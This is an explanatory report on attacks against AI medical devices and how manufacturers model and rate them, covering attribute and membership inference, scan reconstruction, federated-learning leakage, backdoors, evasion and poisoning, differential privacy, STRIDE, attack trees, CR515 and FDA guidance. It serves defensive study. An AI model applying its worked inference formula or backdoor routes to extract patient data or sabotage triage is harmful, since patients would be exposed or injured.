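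The attacker lists every complete record the patient could have, given the known facts, and puts each one through the formula. A record gets more weight if its details are common and if the predicted dose is close to the real one. The attacker then adds up the weights for each gene combination:

score(g) = sum of p(x) × π(y, f(x)) over all possible records x with combination g

Here p(x) is how common the details in record x are, f(x) is the dose the formula predicts for that record, and y is the patient's real dose. The term π(y, f(x)) is the chance that a patient with that prediction needs dose y. The attacker picks the combination with the highest score.

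Suppose a patient takes 21 mg a week and the attacker knows everything about them except the gene. The numbers in this table are invented and are based on the assumption that the formula's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg.

| Gene combination | Share of patients | Predicted weekly dose | How well 21 mg fits (1 = perfectly) | Attacker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
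| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 0.11 | 7% |
| A/G | 34% | 30 mg | 0.67 | 40% |
| A/A | 30% | 20 mg | 1.00 | 53% |

Without the dose, the attacker's best guess would be G/G, which has a 36% chance of being right. Knowing the dose changes the best guess to A/A, which has a 53% chance of being right.

In the experiment, the attack was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common combination. The attack was only about 5 percentage points less accurate than a model the researchers trained specifically to predict the gene. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common version, which was right about 75% of the time, even though the formula used that gene too.

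### Is this a leak or ordinary inference?

Critics point out that much of this kind of result is ordinary statistics. If warfarin patients with A/A generally need low doses, a low dose is evidence of A/A in anyone, including people who were never in the study. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument with smoking. Medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The studies didn't violate his privacy, and some took place before he was born. The paper is about the US census, but the same reasoning applies to warfarin.

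Fredrikson and colleagues' figures largely support this view. The researchers also tried the attack on patients whose records were not used to build the model, and for VKORC1 it was only about 3 percentage points less accurate. So roughly 19 of the 22 points the attack gained came from the general relationship between gene and dose, and the other 3 came from information leaked about people in the training data. This small difference persisted when the researchers divided the patients in other ways.

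In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested the objection. Imputation means filling in a missing fact from similar records, without using the model. In one test, the attacker had to pick the 100 patients in a set of Texas hospital records who were most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the share of correct picks by the number of similar records the attacker already had.

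| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack using only the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker who already had plenty of similar data gained almost nothing from the model. An attacker with only 50 records did twice as well with the weights as without the model, because the model summarized data the attacker lacked. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that attackers can sometimes use a model's weights to learn things they couldn't learn without the model, but can rarely do so using only its outputs.

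They also cite the view that an inference about an individual can be a privacy risk even if that person was never in the training data. This seems right from the patient's side, since an employer who correctly guesses a diagnosis can do the same harm either way. But the distinction matters for a manufacturer, because removing a patient's record prevents only the part of the leak that depends on that record. To prevent the rest, the manufacturer would have to restrict access to the model or make it less informative, which may also make it less useful to doctors.

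### Was this patient in the training data?

Membership inference concerns only leaks about people whose data was used to train the model. Models are often more confident on examples they trained on, especially if they have overfitted, meaning they learned the details of particular examples instead of general patterns. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the classic method. The attacker trains several imitation models on data they control, compares each one's confidence on its training examples with its confidence on other examples, and uses the difference to judge whether the real model was trained on a given example.

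Attacks that try to tell whether a record was in a model's training data can be weak. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports such an attack on Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' health records. The attack compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data with 10,000 others. The model gave each correct token a typical probability of about 14% for the training pairs and 11% for the others. Given one random pair from each group, the attack would identify the training pair about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

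When the researchers set the attack to wrongly flag 1% of people who weren't in the training data, it correctly flagged 1.46% of those who were. Suppose an attacker has the records of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. The attack would flag about 15 of those 1,000 and 990 of the others, so only about 1.5% of the people it flagged would have been in the data. Rewording the questions, as a real attacker might have to, made hardly any difference.

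These figures are for one model and a few methods. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites later research showing that the classic method can substantially underestimate how much a model leaks. Chang and colleagues also warn that medical models are more likely to memorise their training data because they often learn from small, specialised datasets. But the attack on Llemr used the model's exact probabilities, which the chest X-ray tool doesn't reveal.

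In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tried to make their model, EHRMamba2, reveal diagnoses. The model was trained on coded hospital records to predict which codes come next. The researchers gave it part of a training patient's record, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and counted how often the model predicted that condition. They counted a prediction as positive if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the model's attempts.

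When the model received only basic facts such as age and sex, it made no positive predictions. When it received the first 50 codes of each record, it made 202 positive predictions for mental health conditions, and 72% were right, but it found only about 11% of the patients who had such a condition. For infectious diseases, it made 23 positive predictions, and 41% were right.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model memorised a patient. In one case it predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls and a short visit to the emergency department. The researchers marked the second case for further investigation because the record offered no clear reason for the prediction. But falls can be a sign of heavy drinking, so the model may have inferred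 the alcohol abuse from them.

### Can an attacker recover a scan?

Rebuilding a particular patient's X-ray from a triage tool is much harder than guessing a gene. An attacker can search for an image that the tool scores very highly for pneumothorax, but the result will usually be a blurred mixture of typical features, because the tool learned that category from hundreds of patients. The best-known early inversion attack on images targeted face recognition, where each category is one person, so a typical image of the category looks like that person.

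Image generators are a more direct risk because their purpose is to produce realistic images. A generator that has memorised a scan can produce a near copy of it, and if a hospital released that copy as artificial data, it would be publishing a patient's scan. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) tests for copying by looking for close matches between images, and uses a separate membership test to check whether a particular slice of a scan was in the training data.

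Membership tests on generators are easy to misread. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that some images are easier than others for a generator to reconstruct. A generator may reconstruct a plain image well even if it was never trained on that image, so the test has to correct for difficulty. If members and non-members come from different hospitals, a program could also separate them by differences in how the scanners' images look, without using the generator. The 2026 study measured this effect separately. Since no authorised device uses generative AI, these attacks mainly concern manufacturers that use generators to produce extra training images, and hospitals that share artificial scans.

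Federated learning creates another opportunity, because the changes that a hospital sends can contain traces of its images. The simplified model from earlier in this report, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, shows why. If a hospital trains it on a single X-ray x, the change in the weights is:

change in w = c × x

Here c is a single number that depends on the model's error. The change is therefore a brighter, darker or inverted copy of the X-ray, so anyone who intercepts it can see the image.

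With 32 X-rays, the hospital sends the sum of 32 images, each multiplied by a different number, which the attacker has to separate. If the hospital trains for many steps before sending anything, the weights change at each step and the traces of the images mix further. In a real model with many layers, the attacker has to guess the images, calculate the changes they would cause, and adjust the guesses until the changes match. An attack that works on one image may therefore fail under ordinary training conditions. But a hospital can't assume that its method is safe. Chang and colleagues cite a study of split learning, in which one party runs the first layers of a model and passes the intermediate values to another. With heart recordings and similar signals, those values preserved the signal's pattern over time and so leaked more about the patient.

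### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. The developer adds random noise during training, so the same data can produce slightly different models. If K is the training method, and D₁ and D₂ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, then for any set of possible results S:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Adding or removing one person's record can change the chance of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7, so a result with a 10% chance when a woman's record is in the data must have a chance of between about 4% and 27% when her record is missing. Someone who sees that result therefore learns fairly little about whether she was included. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148, and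 the guarantee is very weak.

The formula also limits membership inference. At ε = 1, an attack that mistakes 1% of non-members for members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. The attack on Llemr identified 1.46%, which is below that limit, even though Llemr had no such protection. But the limit applies to every possible attack, while the Llemr figure comes from only one.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested this protection on a warfarin dosing model and found that no value of ε they tried gave both good privacy and good treatment. At ε = 1 or less, the attack was no more accurate for people in the training data than for others, and it could hardly guess the gene. At 5 or more, it was again more accurate for people in the training data. They also simulated 90 days of treatment for 853 patients and compared the private model with standard care, in which everyone starts on the same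 dose. For ε of 5 or less, the private model raised the risk of death and other serious outcomes, to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard care.

This result seems to conflict with Jayaraman and Evans, who found that differential privacy doesn't prevent this kind of inference. The results probably differ because the warfarin model needed so much noise that it lost the general relationship between gene and dose, which the attacker used and the doctor also needed.

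Differential privacy should reduce accuracy less in many newer devices. The warfarin study used methods from before 2014 and fewer than 3,000 patients, and with more data, the same ε generally requires less noise relative to the useful signal. But the problem remains for rare diseases, because a model can learn about a condition with 50 known cases only if those cases affect it noticeably, and differential privacy limits that effect.

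### What an attacker gains over stealing the records

Most criminals would gain much more by stealing patient records than by trying to recover data from a model. A single breach, like the one at Baylor Genetics, can affect millions of people. The warfarin attack produced only a guess about one gene in one patient, and the attacker had to know the patient's dose already. To test whether a record was in Llemr's training data, an attacker needed the record or something very close to it, and someone with that much access to a hospital's files can usually read the diagnosis there.

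A model can be a better target than its training data when an attacker can get only the model. A manufacturer may install the same weights in hundreds of hospitals while keeping the training records on a protected server. An attacker who copies the weights from the least secure hospital can test them for years without contacting the manufacturer. Attackers don't need to break in anywhere to get a published formula, such as those for warfarin dosing.

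Someone who has the record legitimately might also want to use membership inference. For example, a patient who suspected that a company had trained on their scans without permission could use it to look for evidence. At the accuracy Nemecek and colleagues measured, the result would be far too weak to prove anything about one person.

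## How do manufacturers work out what could be attacked?

Manufacturers use threat modelling, a structured way to work out what in a system someone could attack, how they could do it, and how to defend against it. The established methods work well for ordinary break-ins but help less with attacks on the AI model, so analysts can combine them with lists of AI-specific threats. Most real threat models are confidential, but interviews with specialists suggest that many of them work less systematically than the published methods prescribe.

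### Drawing the system

The FDA expects manufacturers to submit a threat model but lets them choose the method. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) refers them to the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) as an educational resource. MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium wrote the playbook with FDA funding after running training sessions for the industry. In 2021, Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official, told MedTech Dive that there was "a real type of gap" in companies' understanding of what to ask.

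The playbook follows four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what is the team building, how could it fail or be attacked, how should the team respond to each threat, and was the analysis good enough? Teams rarely answer them in one pass, because a threat found later often shows that something is missing from the first drawing.

That drawing is usually a data flow diagram. It shows running software, stored data, systems outside the manufacturer's control, and the data that moves between them. For the chest X-ray tool, the main flows would be these:

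| What moves | From | To | Does control change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New X-ray | X-ray machine | PACS | No |
| Copy of the X-ray | PACS | AI server | Yes |
| Result | AI server | PACS | Yes |
| Result | PACS | Worklist program | No |
| Old X-rays and labels | Contributing hospitals | Manufacturer's training set | Yes |
| Updates, including new weights | Manufacturer | AI server | Yes |

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts under different control or protection. On the diagram, a dashed line encloses the parts that share the same control and protection. The team could reasonably draw separate boundaries around the hospital's imaging systems, the AI server, the manufacturer's development systems, and each hospital that supplied training data. Four of the six flows then cross a boundary, and a team short of time would examine those first.

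That choice could lead the team to overlook a real weakness. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans on a route entirely inside a hospital by connecting a small computer between a CT scanner and a PACS network. The equivalent route on this diagram crosses no boundary. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. A team that followed this advice would give the X-ray machine its own boundary and examine the first flow as carefully as the others.

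### Listing what could go wrong

The best-known checklist for this step is STRIDE, which two Microsoft employees published in 1999. The name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the chest X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An intruder logs in to the AI server with a stolen service account |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An intruder alters an X-ray on its way to the AI server |
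| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | An employee changes training labels and denies it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who shouldn't have it | An intruder copies the model's weights |
| Denial of service | Stopping legitimate use | Ransomware encrypts the AI server |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers the system shouldn't allow | A user with permission only to view results replaces the model |

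An analyst can apply STRIDE to each part of the diagram in turn. According to a table in the playbook, all six threats usually apply to running software, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and stored data. For outside systems, the analyst considers spoofing and repudiation. The X-ray diagram has six flows, two of the manufacturer's own programs (one on the AI server and one for training), two data stores (the weights and the training set) and four kinds of outside system. This gives the analyst 44 combinations of part and threat to consider.

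Working through the combinations helps a team see what it has skipped. The playbook's main example is a fictional ankle monitor that helps doctors predict a patient's risk of stroke. A first round of brainstorming produced no repudiation or information disclosure threats against the monitor itself. MITRE and MDIC took this as a sign that the team probably had more work to do.

Every attack on a model fits somewhere in STRIDE. Evasion and data poisoning are tampering, and model inversion is information disclosure. But an analyst using STRIDE may overlook attacks they have never heard of. When considering tampering, they might imagine an intruder who swaps in another patient's X-ray, and suggest comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones. That check probably wouldn't detect a change of two brightness steps per pixel. When considering information disclosure, they might think only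 of stolen files and miss membership inference, which an attacker can attempt using results that the tool gives to any user.

STRIDE also produces a list of separate threats, without showing how an attacker might combine them. An attack tree does that. The analyst writes down an outcome to prevent, then the different ways to bring it about, and then what each of those requires. Here is a small tree for the chest X-ray tool. The tool fails to flag a collapsed lung if any one of these happens:

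- Ransomware stops the AI server.
- An intruder changes the result after the model has produced it.
- An intruder alters the X-ray before the model receives it, *and* knows enough about the model to find a change that fools it.
- Someone plants a backdoor in the training data, *and* later gets the trigger into the patient's X-ray.

If an attack route depends on two things, the manufacturer can block it by preventing either one. For example, if the X-ray machine digitally signed each image and the AI server checked the signature, an intruder could no longer alter images or add a trigger to them on the way to the server. A trigger physically present when the radiographer took the image would still work, and the signature would not prevent ransomware or tampering with the AI's result.

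Safety engineers draw similar trees for accidental failures and use the chance of each fault to calculate the chance of the accident. MITRE and MDIC advise against this calculation for deliberate attacks, because nobody has an effective way to work out how likely a person is to carry one out.

To draw a good attack tree, manufacturers need to know what attackers do. Some of this information is in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which is based on real attacks on ordinary computer systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* explains how to use the catalogue with the four questions, alongside STRIDE or attack trees. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI, can be used in the same way for the device's AI model. Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers, matches data poisoning to the ATLAS entries "Poison Training Data" and "Backdoor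 ML Model". A technique's inclusion in ATLAS doesn't show that anyone has used it against a hospital.

### Six threats to the chest X-ray tool

A full threat model is much longer than six lines. In the playbook's example, one round of brainstorming produced a list of 54 threats to the ankle monitor, its phone app and its cloud service. The list below covers the main ways to stop the X-ray tool, make it give wrong results or get information out of it.

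| Threat | Where it happens | STRIDE category | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | PACS or AI server | Denial of service | Flags stop arriving, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Stolen service account | Connection between the AI server and the PACS | Spoofing, then tampering | An intruder changes "suspected finding" to "no finding" |
| Evasion | Between the PACS and the AI server | Tampering | The model misses a collapsed lung that a radiologist could see |
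| Backdoor | Hospital that supplies training data | Tampering | The model misses collapsed lungs in X-rays that contain the trigger |
| Copied weights | AI server at any customer's hospital | Information disclosure | The attacker can look for patient data or prepare an evasion attack elsewhere |
| Corrupted update | Manufacturer's update system | Tampering | Every customer installs a faulty model |

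Ransomware, stolen accounts and corrupted updates threaten any networked software, but evasion, backdoors and the misuse of copied weights are possible only because the tool contains a trained model. The two groups overlap, since an intruder might use a stolen service account to carry out an evasion attack.

### Choosing defences and checking the work

According to MITRE and MDIC, a manufacturer can eliminate a threat, mitigate it, accept the risk or transfer the risk to someone else.

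Eliminating a threat generally means removing a feature. For example, the AI server could delete each X-ray after processing it, so that an intruder would find no archive to steal. But investigators would then lose the image they could check for tampering with the model's input. As a compromise, the server could keep only a digital fingerprint of each image. If the transfer software doesn't alter images, a mismatch with the PACS copy would show that something had changed, but not what the change was.

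Most threats need mitigation, which means adding controls that make an attack harder or limit the damage. The AI server could refuse any update without the manufacturer's digital signature. The worklist program could show when an AI result is missing, so that radiologists don't assume the tool has checked every X-ray when ransomware has stopped it. To guard against a backdoor, the manufacturer could record who supplied and labelled each training image. Some of these controls depend on people, and MITRE and MDIC point out that writing a warning to a log does little good if nobody reads it.

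Some risk always remains. A company can accept a risk that falls on itself, but when the risk falls on customers, MITRE and MDIC advise the company to treat it as transferred and openly say so. They criticise manufacturers that only tell hospitals to install a device on a secure network, because this makes the hospital responsible for every threat without telling it what the threats are. The X-ray tool's manufacturer could give more useful instructions by naming the service account, telling the hospital to limit it to reading new X-rays and returning results, and explaining which activity in the log should worry the hospital.

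Finally, the team checks that its threat model covers every flow across a boundary and records a decision about every threat. Security testers can then try to break in. If they find a route that the team hadn't listed, the team should look for a fault in its method as well as in the device. MITRE and MDIC warn against treating a lack of past break-ins as a sign that a system is secure. This matters particularly for AI devices, since hospitals would probably miss many attacks on a model.

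### AAMI CR515, the industry's list of AI threats

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, published a list of threats specific to AI on June 23, 2025. The list is in *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices*, usually called CR515, which is 26 pages long and costs $189.

AAMI's Artificial Intelligence Committee wrote the document as a "consensus report", a short format for urgent subjects, because a full standard would have taken longer. The committee's chairs at the time were Jesse Ehrenfeld and Pat Baird, who works for the manufacturer Philips, according to AAMI (2026). The project grew out of a workshop in late 2023 that brought together members of AAMI's AI and cybersecurity committees.

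Baird told AAMI he was worried by a conference talk about researchers who had changed 13 pixels in a photograph of a cat. Their software then identified it as a toaster, with more confidence than before. AAMI's article calls this data poisoning, but it sounds like evasion, because the researchers apparently altered a picture given to a finished model. This confusion supports Baird's argument that the industry needed a shared vocabulary. A manufacturer that mixed up the two attacks might check its training data carefully but leave the images that reach the finished device unprotected.

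CR515 covers threats that are unique to machine learning or that affect it differently from other software, according to the American National Standards Institute's *AAMI CR515:2025*. For everything else, manufacturers have SW96, AAMI's general standard on security risk. A company that used only CR515 could therefore miss ordinary ransomware, which has disrupted hospitals far more often than any known attack on a model.

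The report lists 15 types of threat, but the full list is not free to read. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* names these:

- data poisoning and model poisoning
- evasion
- model inversion and membership inference
- changes to a model's output
- attacks on the supply chain, such as a compromised machine-learning library

Blue Goat Cyber adds model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy of it, and compromise of a company's model development pipeline. That makes nine names, some of which may overlap, so public sources probably leave at least six of the 15 types unnamed. All six threats to the X-ray tool except ransomware seem to fit under one of the nine names.

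The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards, effective February 19, 2026. Manufacturers can now cite it as part of the evidence in an application, but they don't have to. In practice, they may have less choice. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser, told the trade journalist Alyx Arnett that he had seen the FDA copy text from supposedly optional standards into letters about faults in applications. Hogan Lovells also reports a dramatic increase in the agency's questions about AI security, including questions about products with only a USB port and no internet connection.

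Henry finds the list valuable but thinks CR515 doesn't make clear how companies should fit it into the way they already design medical software. Two manufacturers could both say they had considered CR515 after doing very different amounts of work. He suggests that hospitals ask which threats a company modelled, what it assumed about the data going into the device, and how it tests updates.

### Starting from the harm

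With STRIDE, an analyst starts from the parts of a system and looks for threats to each. STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) works in the opposite direction, from the harm back to its possible causes. It developed from a method for preventing accidents, in which engineers treat an accident as a failure to keep a system under control rather than just the failure of one part. For the X-ray tool, the five steps might go like this:

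1. **Loss.** A patient with a collapsed lung comes to harm because treatment starts late.
2. **Hazard.** The patient's X-ray waits behind less urgent ones.
3. **Control action.** The worklist program moves flagged X-rays to the top.
4. **When the action is unsafe.** The program fails to move an urgent X-ray, moves it too late, or moves so many healthy patients' X-rays that urgent ones still wait.
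5. **Constraint.** The program must show which X-rays have no AI result, and must alert staff if the share of flagged cases rises sharply.

The analyst then looks for possible causes. An urgent X-ray might not move up the reading queue because someone altered the image, changed the result or encrypted the server, or because the model made an ordinary error. Staff could respond to a missing result in the same way whether an attack or a server crash caused it.

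The fourth step also reveals a threat that isn't on the list of six. An attacker could make the tool flag nearly everything. Each false alarm would look like an ordinary error, but the reading list would no longer put urgent patients first. A team using STRIDE could also find this threat, but might miss it if they thought of tampering only as a way to hide disease.

Another reason to analyse the whole system is that a company may not know which glucose meter or camera a customer will connect to its software, and each model has its own flaws. In earlier work, Mitra and colleagues examined 15 AI-enabled devices by hand and judged 11 susceptible to false data injection. They looked for known flaws and published attacks but did not attack the devices themselves.

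### What SAMD's 95.3% accuracy means

Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated much of this search. Their tool looks only for false data injection through connected equipment. It picks out the technologies named in a device's documents, such as Wi-Fi or a particular operating system, then retrieves up to ten of the newest known flaws for each technology from a public database. A language model selects the flaws that could let someone alter the data the AI receives. Finally, a language model writes an attack scenario for each flaw, from the attacker's first research to the effect on the patient.

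The researchers tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices. It retrieved 165 flaws and selected 57 as relevant. The researchers checked those 57 by hand and agreed that 36 (63.2%) were relevant. GPT-4o then wrote scenarios for those 36, and two more advanced language models judged them. A scenario counted as correct only if both models accepted every step.

| Device | Purpose | Scenarios | Judged correct |
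|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density on CT scans | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Helps select embryos | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 8 | 100% |

The reported accuracy of 95.3% is the average of the five percentages, so the single scenario for KIDScore D3 counts as much as all 17 for IDx-DR. If each scenario counts equally, the accuracy is 89% (32 of 36). The researchers had removed 21 irrelevant flaws by hand before this test. If SAMD had generated scenarios for all 57 flaws, and those based on irrelevant flaws were useless, about 56% would have been usable.

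To assess correctness, the judges checked whether each step was consistent with the description of the system and the known flaw, and relevant to false data injection. Nobody carried out the attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

It is harder to tell what SAMD missed. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 flaws it had rejected and found none relevant. But SAMD had considered only the ten newest flaws for each technology, and hospital equipment can be old. Mitra and colleagues report that the camera used with IDx-DR came with a computer running Windows 7. An old, unfixed flaw on such a computer might not be among those ten. Many of the five devices' technologies were also missing from the public documents, although a manufacturer could supply its own.

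SAMD's clearest advantage is speed. Its longest run, for IDx-DR, took just over three minutes, while the researchers estimate that the same analysis would take about five and a half hours by hand. They still recommend that a person review the results. A security team could reasonably use SAMD to produce a first list of scenarios, as long as the team didn't assume the list was complete.

### What manufacturers do in practice

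The best evidence on how manufacturers do this in practice comes from *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 12 security specialists who worked for or advised device manufacturers. The companies would not share real designs or threat models, so the researchers invented three devices: an insulin pump with a glucose sensor, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. Each specialist examined two of them for up to 30 minutes and explained their thinking aloud.

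Few specialists worked through the diagrams in order. In 11 of the 24 reviews, the specialist switched between approaches or followed no clear one. In six, they went through the components one by one, and in another six they followed a particular use of the device, such as an operation or a software update. In the remaining review, they went through pairs of connected components. Half the specialists changed their approach between the first device and the second. Some started with a defence they knew and never stated which threat it was for.

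This may not be bad practice. One specialist complained that a formal process kept them from pursuing promising ideas, and someone with decades of experience may find the worst problems faster without one. Thompson and colleagues didn't measure whether the flexible approach found more threats or fewer. More worryingly, they saw nobody check the finished threat model for gaps, which is the purpose of the playbook's fourth question. Only two specialists mentioned that one attack could harm many patients at once. This omission matters for an AI device because hundreds of hospitals may use the same weights.

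Specialists also seem to make little use of software for threat modelling. The only product any of them named was a standalone Microsoft tool, which people reportedly used mainly to draw diagrams. A tool like SAMD would therefore have to fit into a mostly manual way of working.

The study's twelve specialists can't represent the whole industry, and the researchers recruited five of them through the lead researcher's business contacts. In a real project, the specialists would have had more time and the support of colleagues and company procedures, so someone else might have looked for gaps in their work. But all of them worked in organisations with security teams, and a small company without one may do less. The researchers also didn't present any of the three devices as an AI product, so we can learn little from the interviews about how often specialists consider evasion or poisoning.

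A later study suggests that informal threat modelling is common elsewhere too. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, and nearly all used informal methods. Most lacked the time, expertise or tools for anything more systematic. These developers don't have to satisfy a medical regulator, so the result is weak evidence about device makers. The finding matters to device makers mainly because medical software often includes open-source components, whose developers may never have made a proper threat model.

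Manufacturers' public documents give little detail about how they assess security risk. Mitra and colleagues read the summaries that the FDA publishes for AI-enabled devices and found that over 65% either didn't describe an assessment method or described one the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, but recent summaries include one more often. A company may have done an assessment that its summary omits, because the summary contains only part of what the FDA received. The researchers develop their own assessment methods and consider existing ones insufficient for connected AI devices, so other experts might judge fewer of the assessments inadequate.

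Manufacturers have mostly described their methods as a group, not individually. For the playbook, MITRE and MDIC interviewed 12 organisations, including GE Healthcare, Medtronic and Roche, but the playbook combines their answers and doesn't show which company does what. Philips and Siemens Healthineers were not among the 12. Baird's role in CR515 shows that someone at Philips takes attacks on AI seriously, but it doesn't show how the company analyses its own products.

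Companies have good reason to keep detailed threat models secret, because an attacker could use one to learn where the device is weakest and which risks the manufacturer decided to accept. But this secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing how many makers of AI devices have considered evasion, poisoning or inversion, or how well they did it. FDA reviewers see the submitted threat models and could publish anonymous totals without exposing any single product.

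## How do manufacturers rate a threat that has no record of past attacks?

Manufacturers rate how easily someone could carry out an attack and how badly it could injure a patient. They don't estimate how often it will happen, because the FDA considers that impossible for cyberattacks. The ratings help a company decide what to fix, but they depend heavily on judgement, and the best-known scoring system leaves out what happens to the patient.

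### Probability in ordinary device safety

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the safety risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers often split the likelihood into two parts:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the chance that it then leads to harm. For the chest X-ray tool, one hazardous situation is a collapsed lung that the tool doesn't flag. If the tool misses 7% of collapsed lungs, as SmartChest did in Milvue's tests, P1 is 0.07 for each patient who has one. If we assume, for illustration, that one in 100 of these misses delays treatment enough to injure the patient, P2 is 0.01. The probability of harm is P1 × P2, or 0.0007, so a hospital with 200 cases a year should expect about one such injury every seven years.

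The manufacturer can estimate P1 from tests on X-rays, and can get some evidence for the other number from what doctors know about the effects of late treatment. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), a draft technical specification, gives guidance on applying the standard to machine learning.

When the threat is an attacker, P1 depends on whether someone decides to tamper with the hospital's images, which no test on X-rays can measure. P2 could also rise, because an attacker might choose the patients for whom a delay is most dangerous.

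### Why exploitability replaces probability

In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA says that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a cyber incident from historical data or modelling. It tells manufacturers to focus instead on exploitability, meaning how feasible or easy it is for an attacker to use a weakness, and by what technical means.

For attacks on AI models, which have no confirmed cases in clinics, the historical data are certainly too thin.

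The FDA's claim seems too broad for ordinary software flaws, though. FIRST, the organisation that maintains the scoring system described below, also publishes daily estimates of the chance that attackers will exploit each known flaw in the next 30 days. It can do this because attackers have exploited thousands of flaws, enough to train a statistical model. Nobody could build a similar model for evasion in hospitals, because there are no recorded attacks to train it on.

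The FDA used to be less strict. In *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), it said the probability of an exploit was often "very difficult" to estimate. It accepted two conventional substitutes, a reasonable worst-case estimate or a probability of 1. If P1 is 1 in the X-ray example, the tool misses every collapsed lung, and the hospital should expect two injuries a year instead of one in seven years. A manufacturer that sets the probability of every threat to 1 can rank threats only by severity. The FDA suggested that companies consider a scoring system for weaknesses instead.

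Before a product goes on sale, a manufacturer can give a threat the worst-case exploitability rating, as long as it adds suitable defences. If it chooses a lower rating, under the 2026 guidance it should justify that rating for the device's whole life.

### Two assessments that share information

The FDA recommends a safety risk assessment and a separate security risk assessment. AAMI TIR57 explains the principles for connecting the two, and the standard ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets specific requirements for doing so within ISO 14971's framework.

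The security assessment covers more kinds of loss, including the theft of patients' records, which may not injure anyone. A company can also include damage to its own reputation, which the FDA doesn't consider when it judges whether a device is safe and effective.

If a threat could injure someone, the security team has to pass it to the safety team. For altered X-rays, the security team would record that an intruder could change an image between the PACS and the AI server, and rate how easy that would be. It would then tell the safety team that the change could leave a collapsed lung unflagged. The safety file should already contain this hazardous situation, because the model sometimes misses a collapsed lung even without an attack. The safety team can then start from its existing severity rating and add the attack as another cause.

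The security team also has to tell the safety team about its measures, because a security measure can create a safety hazard. Suppose the AI server rejects every X-ray without a valid digital signature. If the X-ray machine's signing certificate expires, the server will reject all the machine's images, and none will be flagged. The safety team could require the worklist program to show when AI results are missing.

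### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The FDA's 2016 guidance covers weaknesses in devices already on the market. The manufacturer places each weakness on a grid that plots exploitability against severity of harm. It then has to decide whether the risk is **controlled**, meaning that the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low, or **uncontrolled**. The FDA accepts that some cases are unclear but still wants the manufacturer to choose one of the two.

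For severity, the FDA offers a five-level scale based on ISO 14971:

- negligible: inconvenience or temporary discomfort
- minor: a temporary injury that needs no professional treatment
- serious: an injury that needs professional treatment
- critical: permanent impairment or a life-threatening injury
- catastrophic: death

The same weakness can be rated as a controlled or an uncontrolled risk. In one FDA example, a device has an open communication port that it doesn't use. The risk is controlled if another feature of the device prevents anyone from installing unauthorised software remotely, and uncontrolled otherwise.

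A risk can be uncontrolled even if there are no known attacks. Another of the FDA's examples is an implant, such as a pacemaker, that an unauthorised person could reprogram because it has a fixed password. The manufacturer knows of no attack and rates exploitability as moderate, but the risk is still uncontrolled because an attack could kill the patient.

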